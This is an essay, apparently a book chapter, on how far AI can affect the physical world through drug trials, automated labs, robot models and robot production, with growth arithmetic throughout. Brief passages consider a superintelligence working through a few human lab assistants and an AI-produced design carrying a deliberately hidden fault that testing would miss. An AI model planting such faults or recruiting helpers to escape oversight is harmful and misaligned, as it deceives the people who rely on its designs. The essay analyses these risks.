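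*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial in patients. The trial, which mainly tested safety, assigned 71 people to one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Between 72 and 83 per cent of each drug group had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 per cent of the placebo group. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

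The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Patients taking 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 ml, with a 95 per cent interval from 10.9 to 185.9 ml. Those taking the placebo lost an average of 20.3 ml, with an interval from −116.1 to 75.6 ml. The difference is about 119 ml. Its margin of error combines those of the two groups:

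√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about −11 to 249 ml. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the improvement over placebo statistically significant, but this simple comparison doesn't support that, because the range includes zero. Testing three doses also raised the chance that one would look good by luck. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the drug works.

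A much larger trial is now under way. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) gives a target of 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, the trial involves 47 centres in China and will mainly measure how fast lung capacity declines. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of this phase if all goes well, which would mean 2029 or 2030.

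### How many designs survive

Rentosertib has got further in clinical trials than most drugs do. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in a study cited by AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed phase I, which mainly tests safety. Only about 40 per cent passed phase II, which usually provides the first real evidence of whether a drug works. If 85 per cent pass phase I and 40 per cent of those pass phase II, 34 of every 100 drugs pass both. Nobody knows what share will pass phase III, since Insilico says that rentosertib is the first drug of its kind to reach it.

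The phase I success rate was well above the industry's usual rate, while the phase II rate was about average and based on few drugs. This pattern would make sense if AI has become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate but is no better than scientists at choosing which proteins to target.

When more designs succeed in early tests, people have to make fewer of them. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De Novo Design of Protein Structure and Function with RFdiffusion*, used an AI model to design proteins that would attach to chosen targets. In laboratory tests, 19 per cent of the designs did so. At that rate, if the attempts are independent, ten attempts have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one success. At a 1 per cent success rate, the same chance would require about 210 attempts. But attaching to a target is only an early requirement for a medicine, as the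 first molecules for TNIK showed.

### Predicted materials and automated laboratories

AI has designed far more new materials than anyone can test. *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which crystals would be stable. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known or predicted materials. GNoME found 2.2 million promising structures, of which about 380,000 were stable by this test. Other researchers had independently made 736 of its structures, equal to about 0.2 per cent of the stable list.

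In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some entries resembled known compounds with one element swapped for another, while others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to calling the entries materials before anyone had found a use for them.

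The two sides disagreed partly because Google DeepMind counted crystals that should be stable, while Cheetham and Seshadri wanted ones that somebody could use. A long list of stable crystals can still narrow a chemist's search for, say, a better battery component. The best test of the list's quality would be to try to make a random sample of its crystals. The 736 known successes aren't a random sample, because chemists choose crystals that they expect to be able to make.

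A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was built to speed up this kind of testing. Its software proposes a recipe based on past research, and robots mix the powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays. A model interprets the X-ray pattern, and if the recipe failed, an algorithm chooses another. *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

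Leeman and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluding that A-Lab had discovered no new materials and that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predictions assumed that each kind of atom had its own fixed place in the crystal, but in many real compounds different atoms share the same places at random. The automated X-ray analysis could not reliably distinguish between these arrangements. The robots could do the physical work quickly, but the system overcounted its successes.

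Automated experiments work better when the result is easy to measure. *GPT-5 Lowers the Cost of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper mixture for making a protein outside living cells. The model proposed experiments, machines ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost was 40 per cent lower than the best previous result. People still had to help run the equipment. The experiments used a single protein, so the recipe may not work as well for others.

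Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Alexandr Wang, who expects AI to surpass people in every field, lists "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" as the remaining gaps. Automated laboratories could help close the gap in experimentation, but A-Lab's difficulties suggest that they need reliable measurements as well as robots.

### The enzyme system and the dispute over credit

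In the spring of 2026 Anthropic set up its own biology laboratory, where people test ideas that come from Claude. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced an early result on 23 September. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Its discovery began when somebody noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA, and Anthropic wanted to know whether AI could find more such oddities.

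The company's scientists told Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, about 950 agents gathered over 200,000 possible examples, identified about 3,500 candidates and chose about 20 for closer study. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes, in viruses that infect bacteria.

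The search took 21 hours, and Anthropic says an expert would need weeks or months. As in the Bun port, the speed came from running many copies at once. If all 950 agents ran throughout, they worked almost 20,000 hours in total, about ten years of full-time work for one person.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists then did all the experiments. They put the repeating DNA into bacteria and found that the cells made small pieces of RNA from it. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, what the system does or whether it could edit genes. Other scientists have not yet formally reviewed the results. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks released by Anthropic. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart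 of the University of Minnesota also found the results interesting but stressed that they were preliminary.

Scripps News adds that shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement, though other news could have contributed. If the announcement caused the drop, investors changed their plans because of an enzyme whose purpose nobody knew.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told elDiarioAR that his team had already identified these sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had not published them (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*). He also denies that they resemble CRISPR. His team had used Claude extensively, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with the model. Mestre says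 Claude had access to his thesis, the laboratory's shared folders and emails with collaborators.

Mestre suspects that Anthropic's scientists already knew about the sequences and steered Claude towards them, or that Anthropic used his data, which he considers less likely. He admits he has no proof that Claude took the finding from his files. Independent discovery is also possible, since anyone who searches the same public DNA data can find the same pattern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

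As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the dispute over credit weakens the discovery as evidence for premise 2. It matters less for premise 4, which concerns effects, because a model's report led a laboratory to run new experiments whether or not the idea was original.

### Written guidance and skilled hands

The chemists who made rentosertib and the biologists who tested Claude's enzyme already knew how to do laboratory work. If written instructions could make up for a lack of training, a system could rely on almost anyone to carry out its designs.

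Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do a series of biology tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the other group. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

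The trial found no sign that AI guidance helped novices complete the whole sequence, but it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial with about 76 people in each group would probably have missed it. Newer models might also give better help, for example by examining photographs of each step.

Over 90 per cent of the novices across the two groups failed, even though they could look up instructions. Many laboratory skills are hard to put into words, such as recognising when cells look unhealthy or noticing that a liquid has not mixed properly. A person who does not notice a problem cannot report it to the model, so the model cannot help correct it.

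If Anyone Builds It suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. The trial doesn't directly contradict this, because the assistants could be trained professionals and the system could be far better than the models of 2025. But the trial does suggest that far fewer people would be suitable helpers than have an internet connection. Professionals are also more likely than novices to recognise a dangerous request, and their employers may control what they can order and make.

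### Designs that people cannot understand

People have often used things before they understood them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they trusted its results. People can trust AI designs for the same reason. The Riemann proof is an extreme case, since mathematicians know it is valid but are still trying to understand it.

Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says that the AI system AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company put it directly into its next AI chips. An earlier proposal removed unnecessary parts from a circuit for multiplying matrices, and engineers had to verify that it still worked correctly before they could use it.

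Testing every possible input is the simplest way to do this, but it works only for small circuits. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 pairs of inputs, which a computer can try in a moment. With two 32-bit numbers there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. Engineers can instead use software that proves that the old and new circuits always give the same answer. They don't need to understand why the new circuit works, but they do need to trust the proof software and to have specified the right behaviour. A proof that the circuit multiplies correctly also doesn't rule out physical problems such as overheating.

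Nobody can write a complete specification for a drug, so its developers use it in stages, with more people at each one. Rentosertib went from 78 healthy volunteers to 71 patients and now to a planned 320. Small trials can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects a share p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the approximate rule

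p ≈ 3/n

If none of the 300 patients in a trial has a certain side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Among a million users, that would be 10,000 people. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug. Slow harms are even harder to detect, because a 12-week trial can't reveal an effect that takes five years to appear, however many patients it includes.

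Staged use also assumes that early failures will be small enough to learn from. This is reasonable for most drugs and for software that a company can withdraw, but much less so for anything that spreads by itself or that people cannot reverse, because the first serious failure could leave no further chance to prevent harm.

Tests are also better at catching accidental faults than deliberate ones. An accidental fault in a program may show up under many conditions, so random testing has a good chance of finding it. A deliberate fault could be triggered by just one of 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and random tests would almost certainly miss it. People who cannot follow a design therefore have to consider whether the system that produced it, or somebody controlling that system, could have deliberately built in a fault. A proof can rule out only the hidden behaviour that the specification covers.

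Another option is to refuse designs that nobody can explain. Google DeepMind lists readable code as an important advantage of Google's data centre algorithm, because engineers can predict what it will do and fix it when something goes wrong. A company could go further and require readability, even if that meant accepting a slightly worse design. If a readable algorithm recovered 0.6 per cent of Google's computing resources instead of 0.7, most of the benefit would remain.

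The more useful an AI's design is, the harder it is to refuse, even if no one understands how it works. A hospital might reject a poorly understood drug that shortened a cold by a day, but few patients with a fatal lung disease would insist on knowing how a treatment worked if large trials had shown that it saved lives. A company that turns down an efficient chip because its engineers can't understand the design may lose customers to a competitor that builds it. If AI designs keep improving faster than people's ability to understand them, people will give up larger benefits each year by insisting on understanding a design before they use it.

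## Robot bodies

A program that controls a robot can act on the world without persuading people, paying them, or relying on them not to stop halfway. How much this adds to premise 4 depends on what robots can do and how many exist. Factories have used robot arms for decades, but most repeat movements that an engineer programmed for a single job. Newer robots run on general models that learn from examples. Many are humanoids, shaped roughly like a person, although some roll on wheels instead of walking.

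### How a robot model works

Most of these models take in camera images and a written instruction, and put out movements for the robot's joints. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the San Francisco startup Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters. Most of them belong to a model that Google had already trained on images and text, and a smaller network called the action expert produces the movements. On most of the company's robots, the model repeats this cycle:

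1. It receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with frames from the last few seconds and the current position of each joint.
2. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into the next 50 commands. The robot carries out 50 commands a second, so these cover one second of movement.
3. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new set based on fresher images. It can therefore correct its movements two or three times a second.

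Cleaning a kitchen requires planning much further ahead than one second of movement, so a second model breaks the job into steps, such as "open the fridge door", for the first to carry out. A third can draw how the scene should look at the end of the step, which helps because the words don't specify where to grip the handle. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also combines reasoning about a task with control of the robot's movements.

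A general language model could do the planning instead. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a laboratory to study robot safety, write that language models can already make high-level plans for robots but are weak at spatial reasoning and intuitive physics. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, was very impressed when his team tried advanced AI models on several robots. Wang, whose company sells robots, gave no success rates.

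### Where the training data come from

Robot models are usually trained by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. The model then learns to imitate the movements. This is slow because each hour of data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time. Toyota's experimental robot ELEY needed about 1,500 repetitions over two weeks to learn to fold T-shirts, according to Minfin's *400 тисяч роботів на заводах Toyota* (2026).

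Language models had a much easier start because people had already filled the internet with text for their own purposes, while nobody had a similar reason to record robots' joint movements. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* estimates that the world has about 500,000 hours of usable robot data and that a basic general model would need tens of millions. Reading 15 trillion tokens of text aloud would take about 1.25 billion hours, or 2,500 times as long as all the robot data. This comparison is rough, because an hour of video and movement contains more information than an hour of speech.

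Developers can supplement their limited data in several ways. Videos of people doing chores show what to do with objects, but not which commands would make a robot do the same. Simulation lets thousands of virtual robots practise at once, but it reproduces real conditions imperfectly. City News Service reports that a model can score only 30 to 60 with simulated data, and about 80 once data from training grounds are added. Raising the success rate above 98 per cent requires data from the production line itself, with its oil stains, changing light and misplaced parts.

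Physical Intelligence also found a way to use low-quality data. Its staff label each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, then prompt the robot at run time for a fast performance of quality 5 with no mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry folding by training models on the best 30 per cent of the recordings, then on larger shares, and finally on all of them. Models trained with the labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, but without the labels the extra data could make models worse. Variety also mattered, since removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

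The shortage may not last long. A large company could employ 10,000 operators who each record 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 20 million hours. Once robots are good enough for companies to put to work, their work will also produce data. A fleet of 50,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would produce 100 million hours. But a robot that loads the same part all year adds little variety, so total hours overstate how much a model could learn.

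### Unfamiliar rooms and tasks

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They gave it three to six instructions in a row, such as to put things away or wipe up a spill, and it followed far more of them correctly than the company's earlier models did. Across the experiments, it often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at tasks it had trained on. It succeeded 60 to 80 per cent of the time at new tasks, or at familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them. If a household robot tried ten new jobs a day and succeeded at 80 per cent of them, it would fail at two a day on average, and some failures would break things.

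One experiment compared π0.7 with people at folding shirts using a large pair of industrial arms. The company had never collected laundry data on these arms, so the model had to transfer what it had learned on smaller, lighter ones. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who steered the same arms by remote control and were also folding shirts on them for the first time, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. The model used a vertical grip that suited the larger arms, whereas the operators who had recorded the training data on the smaller arms often tilted the gripper. However, people folding shirts with their own hands, rather than by remote control, would almost always succeed.

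Another test was to put a sweet potato in an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives the success rate as 5 per cent without guidance and 95 per cent when a person guided the robot. The company then trained the planning model on recordings of this kind of coaching, which did not require anyone to steer the robot's arms. Afterwards, the robot could do such tasks alone about as well as it had with a coach.

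The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the training data included a task very similar to this one, in which a different robot opened an air fryer and put a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence admits that with so much data it is hard to say which tasks are truly new. The company also ran the tests itself, and Exame notes that the field has no widely accepted standard tests that outsiders could use to check its claims. Researchers are trying to build such tests, and *MESA* (2026) proposes a framework for testing how well robots handle new combinations, meanings and positions. Alt and colleagues report that models trained on large and varied robot datasets still fail at unseen tasks in existing tests of this kind.

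### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find walking and grasping easy only because their brains are so well adapted to them.

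The order of difficulty he described was still visible in 2026. That year, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, while humanoids took more than twice as long as a worker to load a part into a machine. Evolution is one possible explanation. Another is that robotics has lacked the vast written records and quick automatic checks available in mathematics. A language model can attempt a proof thousands of times at once, but a robot practising a grip has to wait for its arm to move and for somebody to put the object back.

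If data and practice are the main obstacle, the gap should narrow as both become easier to get, and π0.7 is some evidence that this is happening. Image recognition is a precedent, since it also seemed effortless for people but very hard for machines until researchers had millions of labelled pictures to train them on. Moravec's paradox therefore still describes which skills machines acquired first, but it is little help in predicting how long the others will take.

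### How many robots are at work

Estimates of how many humanoids companies have shipped differ widely:

| Source of the count | Period | Humanoids shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | 2025 | about 16,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | first half of 2026 | over 22,000 |
| International Data (IDC) | first half of 2026 | nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese industry body, China only | first half of 2026 | over 40,000 |
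| Counterpoint Research | first nine months of 2026 | over 38,000 |

The 2025 figure comes from Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*, and the nine-month total from Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* reports Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026, and City News Service reports IDC's. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives the much higher Chinese figure, which comes from an industry committee that presents it in its report as evidence of full-scale use.

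The records of AgiBot, the largest maker, provide a partial check. Counterpoint's figures imply that AgiBot shipped about 5,000 robots in 2025, 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and 4,600 in the third quarter, about 19,300 in all. This fits well with AgiBot's announcement of its 20,000th robot on 24 September. The Chinese body's figure would be right only if the other makers had shipped about two and a half times as many robots as Counterpoint counted. The Chinese body may be using a broader definition of a humanoid.

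In the first half of the year, over 60 per cent of these machines went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, according to Counterpoint figures in United Daily News. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter.

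Ordinary industrial robots are far more common than humanoid ones. China has about 2 million and Japan about 450,000, according to industry figures cited by Darth Sahara (2026) in *Toyota направит 400 тысяч роботов на собственные заводы с 2028 года*. Amazon runs more than a million warehouse robots, none of them humanoid, according to Tech Newsday's *Toyota deploys humanoid robots in factory*.

Vedomosti also states that Toyota will introduce 400,000 humanoids, about ten times as many as were shipped worldwide in nine months. This appears to be a misreading. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), which relies on Reuters, says that Toyota estimates it could need about 400,000 robots of all kinds from 2028, that most would be ordinary industrial machines, and that no budget has been approved yet. According to Minfin, the figure also includes Toyota's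 suppliers. Toyota's Canadian factory has taken on seven humanoids, according to *Toyota hires seven Agility humanoid robots for Canadian factory* (2026).

### What the robots achieve in a factory

ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, uses about 15 humanoid robots to load parts. City News Service reports that the robots could not hold the parts steadily at first and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. A robot now takes 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, and fixed arms can take as little as 10. The company uses humanoids because its lines often switch between products and fixed arms can't adapt directly when the tools change.

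A slow robot can still be worth having if it works long hours. At 37.5 seconds a cycle, a robot that never stopped would load 2,304 parts a day, while a worker taking 15 seconds a cycle would load 1,920 in eight hours. But after a year, the robots at ZhaoFeng had accumulated only about 1,000 hours of running time, compared with the 8,760 hours in a year.

The robots succeed more than 98 per cent of the time. At exactly 98 per cent, a robot fails once in every 50 cycles, or about every half hour, so with 15 robots running, somebody would have to deal with a failure every two minutes. To fail only once in an eight-hour shift, each robot would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent.

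Figure, an American robot maker, tested humanoids at a BMW factory for ten months in 2025 and says they unloaded 90,000 parts. Semafor's *Toyota deploys Agility humanoids at Canadian plant* reports that Figure's robots helped to produce 30,000 cars, so they handled about three parts per car. In the same article, the chief executive of Agility, which makes Toyota's humanoids, claims that its robots pay for themselves within two years compared with a worker on $30 an hour. A full-time worker at that rate earns about $120,000 in two years. IDC's figures imply an average price of about $30,000 per humanoid, but Agility's chief technology officer says that setting up a robot can cost far more than buying it.

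### From 50,000 robots a year to 100 million

Counterpoint expects companies to ship over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. To have effects on the scale of the whole economy, they would probably need to make many millions a year. Suppose the goal is 100 million, slightly more than the number of motor vehicles the world makes each year. That is 2,000 times the present output, and the number of years it would take is

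log(2,000) / log(annual growth factor)

If output doubled every year from 2026, it would reach 100 million in 11 years, in 2037. If it tripled every year, it would take 7 years, until 2033. Output roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, but a small number is easier to triple than a large one. Counterpoint also projects that sales of memory chips for humanoids will grow about 20-fold over five years, according to City News Service. That is 82 per cent a year, and at that rate robot output would take almost 13 years to reach 100 million.

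Existing factories could help produce robots. Mitsubishi Motors plans to use spare space in a Kyoto car plant to make about 1,000 humanoids a month from early 2027, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Mitsubishi Motors to produce humanoid robots* (2026). That rate is equivalent to almost a quarter of the world's output in 2026. Some of the robots will work on Mitsubishi's own production lines.

### Robots that build robots

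If making a robot, including all its parts, takes 2,000 hours of work, then making 100 million robots a year would require 100 million full-time workers. A shortage of labour could stop production from growing, unless robots did the work. The more robots there were, the faster they could make others. Alt and colleagues call the growth of such a self-replicating robot economy an "industrial explosion", a physical counterpart to the feedback loop in AI research.

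A simple formula shows how fast the number of robots could grow. If each robot does enough work in a year to build b new ones, and lasts L years before it wears out, the growth rate is

g = b − 1/L

Suppose a robot works 6,000 hours a year at the pace of the bearing factory, 40 per cent of a worker's speed. It does as much as a person does in 2,400 hours, so b is 1.2. If it lasts five years, g is 1.0 and the number of robots doubles about every eight months. If it lasts only one year, g is 0.2 and doubling takes three and a half years. If it lasts less than ten months, robots wear out faster than they can build replacements.

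These inputs are illustrative, but they show that reliability matters as much as speed, and that robots building robots would not necessarily speed up growth straight away. With g at 1.0, the number of robots would grow 2.7-fold a year, slightly less than output grew in 2026 with human labour. The loop would mainly keep growth going after human workers ran short. At full human speed, however, b would be 3, and with a five-year life the number of robots would grow about 16-fold a year.

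The formula assumes that robots do all the work. If people still had to do a tenth of it, making 100 million robots would take 10 million workers. Today's robots do far less than nine-tenths of the work. In Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the company Almond says it wants its two-armed robot, Axol, to build itself. So far Axol smooths the edges of spacers used in its own assembly, a skill it learned after the team worked on the model for four days. City News Service reports that humanoids are not expected to do the more technical jobs in car production, such as fitting wiring, for at least eight years.

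Specialised materials and parts are a more serious constraint on robot production than bulk raw materials, which are unlikely to be the limit. ELEY weighs about 50 kilograms, so 100 million robots of that size would weigh 5 million tonnes, less than 4 per cent of the weight of the cars the world makes in a year. But a robot with 30 motorised joints needs 30 compact motors, often with rare-earth magnets, as well as gears and sensors. At 100 million robots a year, that is 3 billion motors. The world would also need many more of the mines and precision machine tools used to produce these parts, and whichever grew most slowly would limit how fast robot production could grow.

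### Whether hardware or software is the limit

A far more capable AI could improve robots immediately only if software is what limits them. If the limit is weak hands or motors that wear out, the AI could design better parts, but somebody would still have to make them.

Putting a person in control is a good way to tell whether a robot's body or its software is the problem. If a robot fails under its own software but succeeds when a skilled person steers it, the body was good enough and the software was the problem. The air fryer test is similar, because spoken guidance alone raised the success rate from 5 to 95 per cent. In the shirt-folding test, by contrast, replacing the software with an experienced operator made almost no difference. This suggests that the arms, the two-fingered grippers or the remote controls limited the operators, although practice would probably have improved their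 results.

Investors seem to think that both rob
 hands and the software that controls them need work. City News Service reports that investment in complete humanoids has fallen noticeably in 2026, while more money has gone into dexterous hands, touch sensors and the models that control them. Humanoids that can lift heavy loads are also still too unreliable to work on their own near people. Better software might make them safer, but a heavy machine could still hurt someone if a part fails.

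Some people expect superintelligent language models to solve robotics once they exist. Alt and colleagues reply that robotics has no single solution, because different jobs need different physical and mental skills, which models will acquire gradually through real-world use. This fits how robots learn today, but it is a weaker argument about future systems. A system much better than today's models might need far less practice, just as people can learn to drive in tens of hours.

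Better software could spread quickly, since a company can send a new model to every connected robot at once. It could also control machines that already exist. One of Physical Intelligence's partners uses the company's technology in an unoccupied wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah. Humanoids would add little at first, because companies shipped only about 54,000 of them between the start of 2025 and September 2026. Even if perfect software made each one as useful as five full-time workers, they would do the work of 270,000 people.

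## How far physical work and institutions slow the effects

With so few capable robots at work, even a system that thought far better than any human would have to wait for people to build things, cells to grow and officials to make decisions. The slowdown would depend on what share of a project's time goes to thinking.

By Amdahl's law, if thinking takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

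1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. The table gives the overall speed-up in some typical cases:

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a project needs 50 weeks of thinking and 50 weeks of laboratory work, making the thinking 100 times faster shortens the project from 100 weeks to 50.5. Making the thinking instant would save only another half week, but halving the laboratory work would save 25 weeks. Once a system thinks quickly, most further gains must come from shortening the other steps.

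### Shortening the other steps

Suppose a chemist wants to know which of 1,024 doses is the lowest that kills a type of cell, and each test takes a week. Working up from the bottom one dose at a time could take almost 20 years. Testing the middle dose, discarding half the range and repeating takes ten weeks. If the chemist runs 31 evenly spaced tests at once, each round narrows the range to 1/32 of its size, so the search takes two weeks.

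Choosing the tests well saved the most time here and required no extra resources. Running them in parallel saved another eight weeks but took 62 tests instead of ten, so it needs more equipment and materials. Parallel testing also can't shorten any single test, so a drug's slow side effects still take a long time to find.

Simulation could save more time by replacing slow experiments with computation. If a program could predict what each dose does to the cells, the chemist would only have to confirm the prediction. But the programmer's knowledge of how cells work limits the simulation's accuracy, and much of that knowledge has to come from experiments.

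### How little data a strong mind might need

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly overestimate how many experiments a superintelligence would need. He makes the case in a short story, *That Alien Message*, set in a world where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, and over a month and a half the flickers encode a picture of another universe in about 4.2 million bits. Another picture follows every ten years. Between pictures, people work out what laws of physics could have produced them, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

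Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame, though it might not yet prefer that theory to Newton's.

The mathematics allows something like this. On average, one bit of data rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could in principle pick out one possibility in a million, and a single video frame contains far more than 20 bits. Human scientists learn far less from their data than this limit allows. However, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, a bit provides no information about a quantity it is unrelated to. Einstein's and Newton's predictions for a falling apple differ by only about one part in a billion, which is too little for a webcam to detect. The video might suggest the right theory, but choosing between the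 two would take other data, such as careful observations of Mercury's orbit.

Coming up with a good explanation is only part of practical work. A system that listed every plausible reason a drug might fail would still have to find out which ones applied.

### Decades of progress in a few years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects experiments to remain a serious constraint. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He estimates what they could achieve by asking what each task needs besides intelligence. A laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow, for example, gains little from more intelligence.

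Amodei's list of constraints includes the speed of experiments, missing data, unpredictable systems, laws and the limits of physics. Particle physicists, for example, already have many theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better with the same data, though it might help build a bigger accelerator sooner.

He nevertheless predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to use it to edit genes, in large part because nobody had thought of doing so.

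CRISPR is a famous success, though, and many other projects had a good idea early and then spent years in the laboratory. By the rule above, thinking 100 times faster would make the average project ten times faster only if thinking took up about 91 per cent of the project's time, which is implausible for most of biology. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on running many more projects side by side and on AI finding quicker ways to experiment. Running ten times as many projects could produce ten times as many discoveries a year without speeding up any single project, but it would take a lot more laboratory work.

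Amodei is much more doubtful that a century of progress could happen in a single year. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers would have to get too many experiments and instruments right the first time.

### The pace of people and organisations

Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect the economic effects to take decades even if AI improves quickly. A company can release a product to the whole world in a day, but its customers still have to change how they work. Their main example is electric power, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained little until their owners rearranged them around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

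Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Self-driving cars improved through a feedback loop similar to AlphaZero's, in which better driving produced better data. This took over two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because each mistake could kill someone.

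AI could spread faster than electricity did, for two reasons. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to use electricity, but an AI system that could do a whole job might simply take over a worker's email account and duties. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Today's agents still make too many mistakes to take over most jobs, so neither reason carries much weight yet, but both become stronger as the agents improve.

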